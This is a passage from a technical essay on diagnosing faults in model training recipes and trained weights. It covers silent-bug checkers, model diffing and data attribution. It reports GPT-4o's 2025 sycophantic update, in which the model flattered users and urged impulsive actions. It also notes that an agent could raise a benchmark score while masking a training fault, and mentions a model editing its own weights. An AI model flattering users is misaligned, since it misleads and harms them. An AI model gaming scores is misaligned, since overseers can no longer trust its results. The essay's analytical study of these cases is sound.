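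Checks that compare longer loss curves can also raise false alarms. Nvidia's Megatron-Bridge software includes a standard convergence check that compares the loss curves of two runs. Fan and colleagues applied it to 27 runs of the same recipe for GLM-4.7-Flash, using each run in turn as the reference for the other 26. The check rejected the run in 151 of the 702 comparisons, or 21.5%. Spikes in the model's loss during its first ten steps are probably why it rejected so many, since 132 healthy runs in the main test passed the same check.

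A false-alarm rate that high makes an alarm hard to act on. If one run in 20 had a fault and the check caught every fault, only about one alarm in five would be real. ATTUNE therefore reports the convergence check's result but doesn't reject recipes because of it.

More steps and a repeated run give a fairer comparison. The team ran 1,000 steps of training twice with one recipe that the gate had passed and once with the original recipe. Over the last 100 steps, the new recipe's loss differed from the original's by 0.89% on average, and its two runs differed from each other by 0.93%. Any difference between the recipes was therefore within the noise band. This is good evidence for that recipe, but it required three long runs.

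Fan and colleagues argue that update faults matter less for ATTUNE because its agent changes settings, not code. That is reasonable for a system that tunes speed, but an agent that edits training code, or a search that writes a new optimizer, changes the part of the program where this gate detects no faults.

### Comparing gradients and weights

A check can find update faults if it looks at gradients and weights instead of the loss. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TTrace*, compare a run spread over several GPUs with a version of the same model on a single GPU, which is simpler and less likely to contain bugs. Both versions start from the same weights, see the same data and run for one step. TTrace records the inputs, outputs and gradients of each part of the network, along with the weights after the update. It then joins the pieces from the different GPUs and measures how far each array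 $B$ is from its counterpart $A$ in the reference:

$$\text{error} = \frac{\lVert A - B \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert}$$

It is hard to know how large an error rounding alone could cause, so TTrace runs the reference a second time with its inputs changed by about one rounding error and measures how much each array changes. A correct distributed run should show errors of similar size. In the tests, bugs caused errors around 100 times the size of a single rounding error. Rounding in bfloat16 changes a number by at most about 0.4%, so a bug shifted the arrays by tens of percent.

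An early fault also distorts everything after it, so the first report may show errors in almost every layer. To find the source, TTrace overwrites the input of each part with identical values in both versions. This stops errors from spreading, so only the faulty part still gives a different output.

TTrace detected all 11 known silent bugs reproduced from the public issue lists of Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework, and a related Nvidia library. It also found three new ones, which Nvidia confirmed. Several were in the update path. In one, the optimizer failed to update the weights, and in another, GPUs didn't synchronize the gradients of the router that assigns tokens to experts. TTrace detected a bug in the word embeddings in 54 seconds, while the training loss took 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to drift 3% from the reference.

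TTrace's threshold depends on the network not amplifying small changes very much. The proofs assume this and justify it for transformers with freshly initialized weights. In a model about to diverge, small differences may grow quickly, which would raise the threshold and could hide a bug. TTrace is therefore likely to be more useful before a long run than during a spike.

For newly released models, Wen and colleagues use the model's own published code as the reference. Their system, Plumbline, found 32 silent problems. Comparisons of single parts with a reference were the first checks to detect 29 of them, while short complete training runs were the first to detect only one. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that had passed the checks on overall training.

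Plumbline measures gradient errors as multiples of the noise floor, which is the larger of the error from rounding and the error from repeating a run. A component fails if its error is more than four times that floor. The largest error in healthy runs was 3.44 times the floor, and the smallest among known defects that failed was 4.35 times. The threshold separated the two groups in these tests, but with little room on either side.

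A separate check recalculates each optimizer update in 64-bit precision from the settings in the recipe. If the rounding tolerance might hide a fault, the check adds that fault to a copy of its input each time it runs, and passes only if it detects the fault.

One of the bugs shows how a fault can stay hidden until the optimizer changes. When Plumbline's team split DeepSeek-V4-Flash across eight GPUs, some normalization weights received eight times their proper gradient. Under AdamW this would barely affect the weights' updates, because dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ cancels the factor, although the inflated gradient can still affect clipping. Lion's sign function would also hide the error. With plain gradient descent, the steps would be eight times too long. If a search replaced AdamW with a rule that responds to gradient size, the run might fail for the first time, and engineers would naturally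 blame the new optimizer.

### Learning rules from healthy runs

Some checks need no reference run of the same model. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes TrainCheck, which monitors healthy training programs and learns rules that should also hold in others. Typical rules are that two copies of a weight stay equal and that a call to the optimizer changes the weights.

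A bug in training BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model, shows why such rules are useful. Although the run used tensor parallelism, each GPU kept a full copy of the small normalization layers. The optimizer code clipped the gradients of these layers on only the first GPU, so the copies slowly diverged. Loss and accuracy looked normal, and nobody noticed the problem for 10 days.

TrainCheck learns the rule that this bug breaks in three steps:

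1. It records function calls and weight values in healthy runs, then uses templates to propose rules. One proposal is that any two weight arrays are equal.
2. It looks for cases where each proposed rule holds and where it fails. For every case where this one held, there were 38 where it failed, since most arrays have no reason to be equal.
3. It searches for a condition that separates the two groups. Here the arrays must have the same name, be on different GPUs and not be marked as split. Under this condition the rule always held.

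A method that kept only rules with high success rates would have discarded this one. TrainCheck discards a rule if it can't find a condition that determines when the rule applies. Learning rules takes little compute, since all the rules in the evaluation came from runs of at most 100 steps on at most four GPUs.

TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 reproduced real silent errors within one training step. It also found six previously unknown bugs in popular libraries. With only 20 cases, the result is compatible with a true detection rate of about 68% to 99%. The sample is also biased, as in the TTrace tests, because researchers can only reproduce silent errors that somebody eventually noticed and explained. Errors that nobody has noticed may be harder to detect.

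TrainCheck is designed to check whether the program does what it should, not whether its settings are good. A search could pick a learning rate that makes the model diverge while every function call still happens in the right order and every copy of a weight stays equal. *torchtest2* uses hand-written rules instead of learned ones, and needs only a model and one batch. It checks, for instance, whether the weights change and whether one example affects the output for another. Such rules also apply when the optimizer was found by search, but they can't show whether it is a good choice.

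### When no reference run is correct

Comparing a run with a reference works when a change should leave training the same, such as splitting a model over more GPUs. Replacing AdamW with a new optimizer is meant to alter every update after the first loss, so a difference from the AdamW run doesn't indicate a fault. Perfect agreement would be more suspicious, since it could mean that the code never switched to the new optimizer. ATTUNE's gate avoids this problem by rejecting any change to the optimizer, schedule or data, which are the parts that automated searches are meant to change.

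Engineers can still compare much of the run with the old recipe. The loss and gradients at the first step don't depend on the optimizer, so they should match. If they don't, the fault is outside the optimizer. To test the optimizer itself, engineers can run its fast production code and a slow, simple version of its formula on the same gradients and compare the updates. With Lion, for example, this would reveal that $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ had been swapped. If the formula came from a search, the search record has to contain the exact formula. For a learned optimizer, the network's weights take the place of the formula.

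Saved state is even easier to check. Wen and colleagues found that after a restart of GLM-5.3-Flash, the optimizer's step count had been lost. The loss then differed from that of an uninterrupted run by up to 3.7%, whereas repeated uninterrupted runs differed from each other by at most 0.02%. Comparing the optimizer's state just after loading with the saved state reveals this kind of fault, without anyone having to interpret the numbers.

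Some formulas make the comparison of updates less precise. Among the +1s and −1s of Lion's update, a rounding error can flip an entry that was almost zero before Lion took its sign. If a fraction $p$ of the entries flip, the relative error of the whole update is

$$\frac{\lVert A - B \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert} = \frac{2\sqrt{pN}}{\sqrt{N}} = 2\sqrt{p}$$

where $N$ is the number of entries. If just 1% flip, the error is 20%, which in another part of the network would look like a bug. TTrace's method of changing the inputs slightly would allow for these flips, but only by setting a threshold so high that real faults of the same size could pass. It would be better to compare $u_t$, the update before that step, because rounding changes it only slightly.

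All these comparisons show only whether the code follows the recipe. A data check can show whether 10% of the tokens are medical text, but not whether 10% is a good share.

To check a component found by search, an engineer needs a prediction of how it should behave. One such prediction comes from the proof that Lion keeps weights within $1/\lambda$. This limit applies to any correct run, so an engineer can check it without a second run for comparison. The expectation that a mixture stops helping after a few passes through scarce data is a weaker prediction, but an engineer can test it too. Somebody has to work out the mechanism to get such predictions, as with the stability limits of Adam and Muon.

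### Finding, explaining and repairing

A check may find a fault without explaining it. The TrainCheck paper discusses a bug in PyTorch's compiler that stopped the model from learning if the program ran a step that only made predictions. Anyone who looked could see that the weights had stopped changing. The best clue to the cause would have been when they stopped, but nobody could tell that unless the program had logged the loss at every step.

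A repair can also work without removing every fault. BLOOM's developers dealt with repeated explosions in the loss by switching from float16 to bfloat16 and clipping the gradients. The clipping code in the bfloat16 optimizer contained the silent bug that later made the normalization layers drift.

AI agents now attempt all of this work. In Plumbline, an agent starts from the records of a failed run and narrows the search from the whole run to one GPU, one component, one operation and then a line of code. At each stage it chooses the test that needs the fewest resources to potentially disprove its current hypothesis. It then reruns the failed job with a single change to confirm the cause or the fix. Of its 61 diagnoses, 50 traced the problem to the code, and Wen and colleagues report a confirmed fix or workaround for every problem.

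These explanations deserve more trust than an untested note in a search log, or than the lessons in ATTUNE's catalog, about a fifth of which were wrong. But the agent had help from a second agent, which reconstructed each finding from the raw records, and from a human reviewer, who approved the plans and confirmed the problems. There was also no list of the actual faults to check against, so the 61 diagnoses don't show how many faults the system missed.

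An agent can also improve a recipe without much diagnosis. Fan and colleagues ran ATTUNE on two models, with and without access to logs and performance profiles. Without them, the agent saw only each run's score and whether it had finished. On GLM-4.7-Flash, it made training 73% faster on average without access and 88% faster with it. On Nemotron-3-Nano, the gains were 47.5% without access and 49.4% with it. With five searches per version, either difference could be due to chance. Reading the logs may well help, but a large gain doesn't prove that the agent understood why the recipe had been slow.

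The same caution applies to *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), an environment where agents try to improve a language model. An agent can fine-tune and evaluate the model, then use loss curves, results on individual tasks and full transcripts of what the model did to work out why a candidate failed before trying another. The environment keeps its own record of each training run, so nobody has to rely on the agent's account.

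Six AI models took part as researchers, each with a budget of \$500 per benchmark. They could change the training data, the training settings and the harness, the code that lets a model use tools and act on a task. The score is the average share of the remaining gap to 100% that an agent closes across five benchmarks. Claude Opus 5 did best with 0.48. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, it raised the target model's result from 17.67% to 50.33%, which closes

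$$\frac{50.33 - 17.67}{100 - 17.67} \approx 0.40$$

of the gap. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, it went from 31.67% to 97.78% and closed about 97%.

These gains are large, but the score measures only the final system, not whether the diagnosis was correct. An agent loses nothing for a wrong diagnosis that happens to lead to a useful change. Improving the harness can also compensate for weaknesses in the model. In another experiment, Meng and colleagues kept the weights fixed and let an agent revise only an existing harness, and results on a test of command-line tasks rose from 30.34% to 40.82%. An agent could therefore get a high score by improving the surrounding code while masking a training fault, which would be little help to someone who has to debug the next training run.

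A test that scores explanations needs problems whose causes are known. OpenAI built OpenAI-Proof Q&A from such problems, using real bottlenecks in its own research. Real problems come with the misleading symptoms that engineers face, which planted faults may lack. Wen and colleagues note that AIOpsLab, a cloud computing benchmark, already plants faults and scores agents' diagnoses. There seems to be no comparable public benchmark for failed training runs.

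Such a benchmark would have to include healthy runs, so that an agent couldn't do well by always reporting a fault. It would score separately whether the agent noticed the problem, named the right component, predicted the effect of changing that component, and produced a repair that still worked in a longer run. Researchers could also plant the same fault in the same recipe and give one group of agents or engineers the recorded reasons for each component, a second group no reasons, and a third group wrong reasons, since a search record may well contain some. Comparing the groups' time, reruns and correct diagnoses would show how much the recorded reasons help and how much harm wrong ones do.

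## How debugging a recipe differs from debugging trained weights

A model's weights also come from an automated search. Gradient descent set them to lower the loss, and nobody can explain why any single weight has the value it does. Researchers still find faults in trained weights and sometimes repair them, so diagnosis is possible without such explanations. But engineers can run different tests on weights than on recipes.

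| | Recipe | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Can an engineer read it? | Mostly, as code, formulas and percentages | Every number is visible, but few have a known meaning |
| Does it divide into parts? | Yes, into components with names and settings | Into layers and matrices, which rarely match behaviours |
| Can the engineer remove a part and repeat the run? | Yes, by training again | Yes, by changing the weights and running the model again |
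| What does one test take? | A training run | Seconds to hours of running the model |
| Can the engineer confirm the answer? | Yes, if a rerun with one change removes the fault | Partly, since an edit can locate a fault but not its origin in training |

### Reading the numbers

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of some small image classifiers as text and asked what the classifiers had learned to recognize. Each had about 125,000 weights, and Claude could not run the classifiers or use tools.

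Claude did well at local arithmetic. From the running averages in one network's normalization layers, it correctly inferred that the network had taken about three training steps. By default, these averages move a tenth of the way towards the data at each step, so 73% of the starting value remains after three steps. But Claude mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one trained on the animal photos of CIFAR-10. When Ahmed reordered the outputs of a real CIFAR-10 network, Claude still found which outputs belonged together, but misnamed every pair of classes it interpreted. Even with the values scrambled within each array, its best guess was CIFAR-10. Most of these results come from single runs, but they suggest that Claude filled gaps with familiar datasets instead of following the calculation through the layers.

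Takehi and colleagues at MIT had been more optimistic a few days earlier, reporting that GPT-6 Astra could read a small network's weights and name the game it had learned to play. But as Ahmed recounts, Astra couldn't tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It succeeded when it could inspect their attention patterns, which show what a model does with actual text.

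### Changing a part and testing again

*Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026), a Russian news report, describes how the MIT group also had Astra repair Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that kept repeating itself. Before the repair, 93% of the model's answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, hit the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra studied the model's answers to practice problems, traced the looping to one direction in the weights of layers 15 and 19, and changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. Afterward, 33.1% of answers hit the limit, and accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

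The same approach brought no significant gain on Gemma 3 270M, which hardly looped. Its ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause. Whether an engineer can find a part of the trained weights to fix therefore depends on the fault. Size may matter too, because the repaired models are thousands of times smaller than Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*.

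Edits like these are quick to test. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight and token, while running the model takes about two. MATH-500 can use at most about 16 million tokens at that limit, so testing a model trained on 11 trillion tokens, the amount planned for SmolLM3, would take at most about one two-millionth of the operations used to train it. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that edited its own weights on one GPU in a few hours, with up to 20 trial runs per session. In eight sessions it submitted three edits and withdrew five, and the best edit raised its accuracy on mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The newspaper found no independent replication.

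Retraining a model without a component shows what the component adds, because the rest of the model adapts to its absence. Cutting a part out of a finished model gives the other layers inputs that didn't occur in training. A large drop in accuracy then means that this model depends on the part, but a model trained without it might have done just as well.

The Qwen repair also does not explain why the model learned to loop. Astra used the weights and outputs to find a fix for this copy, but a team that trained the next version on the same recipe could get the same fault again.

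### Comparing two checkpoints

An engineer with a good checkpoint and a bad one can look for what changed between them. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) defines model diffing as comparing two models' internal representations to work out how the models differ. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) presents a simple version, the Activation Difference Lens, which compares a model before and after fine-tuning and doesn't require access to the fine-tuning data.

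1. Run both models on the openings of 10,000 random web texts. At each of the first five tokens, record the activations (the numbers the network passes on) halfway through the layers.
2. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and average over the texts:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \left( h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x) \right)$$

3. Translate the average into tokens, for instance by passing it through the model's own output layer.
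4. Add a multiple of the average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary prompts. This exaggerates the change, so the answers begin to resemble the fine-tuning data.
5. Give these results to an AI agent, which guesses what the fine-tuning was for and tests the guess by questioning both models.

Here $h_j(x)$ is the list of activations at position $j$ of text $x$, and $N$ is the number of texts. The texts have little in common, so differences specific to one text mostly average out, leaving a constant shift.

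The researchers tried this on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the tokens included "stocks" and "investments", although the web texts had nothing to do with finance. Compared with an agent that could only prompt the models, an agent with these results did more than twice as well at identifying the broad purpose of the fine-tuning and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. When the researchers removed the shift, the models got worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated data.

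In these tests, the models' internals revealed something about the training history, but each model had been fine-tuned on a single narrow subject. The researchers suspect the shift is a form of overfitting, and mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed it. A production update that combines many kinds of data may leave much fainter traces.

A more elaborate tool, the crosscoder, learns one dictionary of features from the activations of both models. The engineer then looks for features that only one model uses. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that existing crosscoders aren't sensitive enough to pick up subtle changes from fine-tuning, and proposes a version that focuses on those changes.

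Finding the differences between models may not require looking inside them. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares a method based on internal features with a language model that describes the differences in natural language. The two performed about equally well, and the language model's descriptions were usually more abstract. The researchers had to propose their own evaluation measures because the field had no established ones.

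A diff also combines the effects of everything that changed between the two checkpoints, so the engineer still needs to isolate the effect of one recipe edit by comparing checkpoints that differ only in that edit.

### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

Data attribution starts from a behaviour and looks for the training examples responsible. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) states the question as a counterfactual: how would a prediction change if someone altered or removed one example? The direct answer would take a complete retraining for every example, which is out of the question for a large model. Influence functions estimate the answer from the finished weights:

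1. Express the behaviour as a number $\phi(\theta)$ that depends smoothly on the weights, such as the loss on a set of test answers. *Concept Influence* (2026) uses a definition of this kind.
2. Imagine giving one training example $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ in the training loss, on top of the average over all $n$ examples:

$$\hat\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left[ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta) + \varepsilon L(z, \theta) \right]$$

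3. At the minimum, the gradient of this expression is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\varepsilon$ shows how the best weights would move:

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

4. Multiply by the gradient of the behaviour to get the influence of the example:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, \phi) = -\nabla\phi(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

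$H$ is the Hessian of the average training loss. Removing the example corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/n$, so the behaviour should change by about $-\mathcal{I}/n$.

In a model whose single weight learns the average of $n$ numbers, removing one number shifts the average by $n/(n-1)$ times the estimate, so with a thousand numbers the error is only 0.1%. But removing half of the numbers shifts it by twice the sum of their estimates. The estimates are least reliable for large removals like this, which include the case where an engineer wants to know what would happen without a whole data source.

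Influence estimates have further errors in language models because training usually stops before it reaches a minimum and the Hessian is far too large to calculate exactly. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of reweighting or removing the examples.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) avoids the Hessian. The method adjusts one copy of the model towards a given output and another copy away from it, then compares each training example's loss under the two copies. Let $\phi$ be the loss on that output. If each adjustment is a single small step of size $\eta$, the difference is about

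$$2\eta\, \nabla\phi(\hat\theta)^\top \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

which is large when learning the example would also make the output more likely. The team reports strong agreement with models it retrained from scratch. Retraining is the right check, but a team with a very large model could hardly afford to repeat it.

Different attribution methods can also point to different training examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of method may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. An engineer in a hurry might also do this unintentionally.

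Data attribution is also limited to faults in the data. SmolLM3 fell behind its predecessor because of a repeated random seed, and no training example was responsible. Data attribution would miss a bad learning-rate schedule for the same reason.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage and began returning to an earlier version the next day. Like a rollback after a loss spike, returning to the earlier version required a saved model but not an explanation of what had gone wrong.

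The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Reward signals score the model's answers during reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

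Before launch, the model's scores on standard evaluation sets generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. No evaluation required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive signals from users.

The trial with users was probably a poor safeguard because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data the new reward used. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would tend to do well in that trial. The SmolLM3 team had a similar problem when its comparison runs contained the same bug the team was looking for.

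OpenAI looked for the cause in the training history, by considering what had changed and what behaviour each reward encouraged. Its account describes no analysis of weights or activations. It also does not establish the cause; the company calls its explanation an early assessment and writes only that each change "may have played a part". Its first explanation, excerpted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account reports retraining the model without the feedback reward. Testing every combination of just the three changes OpenAI named would require eight versions of the update and a measure of sycophancy to compare them.

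The people who trained this model chose the changes themselves and knew the reason for each one. The fault still occurred, but knowing the reasons gave them a possible cause to investigate. They had added the feedback reward so that the model would learn from what users liked, and users sometimes like agreement. If a search had adjusted the balance between rewards instead, the engineers would have had only the new numbers to start from.

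### Where the goblins came from

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. It found that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts that the habit grew over later versions, but no failed evaluation or jump in a training metric pointed to a particular change.

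Usage data after GPT-5.4 provided the first real clue. A personality setting called "Nerdy", which instructed the model to be playful, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other ChatGPT responses. This pointed to the training for that personality. With help from the coding agent Codex, the team compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

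The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, so it didn't yet explain goblins elsewhere. The team therefore tracked mentions during training, with and without those instructions, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. It also found the two words in many of the examples used for supervised fine-tuning of GPT-5.5. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread beyond the Nerdy setting, and describes a loop in which the reward favoured creature metaphors, the model wrote more of them, and some of those outputs became supervised fine-tuning data.

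The answer again came from outputs and training history. The team needed to find the source of the newer models' preference for goblins. Comparing internal features might have revealed the preference, but users had already noticed it.

This explanation has better support than the one for sycophancy because the team measured several steps in the causal chain. Goblin mentions fell after the company withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but that mainly shows that the personality's instructions had elicited them. The company also removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data, but the published account does not report how a model retrained that way compares. GPT-5.5 had started training before the team found the cause, so the company added an instruction to suppress goblin mentions in Codex.

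The stated reason for the reward, to encourage a playful style, was correct but did not point to goblins. It may have helped the team connect the reward with the personality, but the audit needed only outputs and their scores. The same audit would have worked on a reward function found by search, as long as someone had kept the outputs and scores.

### When the recipe contains weights

A learned optimizer is part of the recipe, but it is also a set of trained weights. An engineer can probe it as easily as any other trained network, but if it fails, the engineer has a second training history to investigate.

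A company called doubleAI claims to have mixed the two more thoroughly. In its *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), an AI agent reads a network's internal state during training, works out what the network is failing to learn, and changes the data, the objective, the update rule or the architecture. The agent writes small programs and inserts them as "code layers", while gradient descent continues to train the rest of the network, including how much it relies on each new layer.

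doubleAI reports that a transformer trained on CLRS-Text, a benchmark of classical algorithms, handled the input sizes it had trained on but failed at sizes in between. Code layers added during training raised accuracy at those sizes from 33% to 79%. In another experiment, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, acting as the agent on itself, raised its accuracy on two mathematics competitions from 64% to 71%. No outside group seems to have checked these results, which doubleAI calls early. doubleAI also has a commercial interest in them. According to Globes' *Amnon Shashua's doubleAI unveils code execution model*, the company has raised \$200 million and recently opened early access to a product that modifies code as it runs.

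doubleAI reports that layers added during training worked differently from the same layers put in at the start. If this holds up, an engineer could no longer treat the recipe as fixed before training begins. To reproduce the model, the engineer would need to know not just the final architecture but also when each layer was added and what the network looked like at that point.

Removal experiments would become ambiguous as well. Suppose a fault appears after the agent's fifth intervention and the engineer suspects the second, which added a layer. Removing that layer from the finished network tests what the network now depends on. Retraining without the layer changes the network the agent reads, so its next three decisions may change. Replaying the original decisions from a log would hold them fixed, but the agent made them for a network that contained the layer.

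Saving the weights, optimizer state and data position just before each intervention would make this easier. The engineer could then resume from the second intervention with and without the change, and compare the two runs up to the third. To study a fault that appears later than that, the engineer would still have to replay the later decisions or let the agent make new ones.
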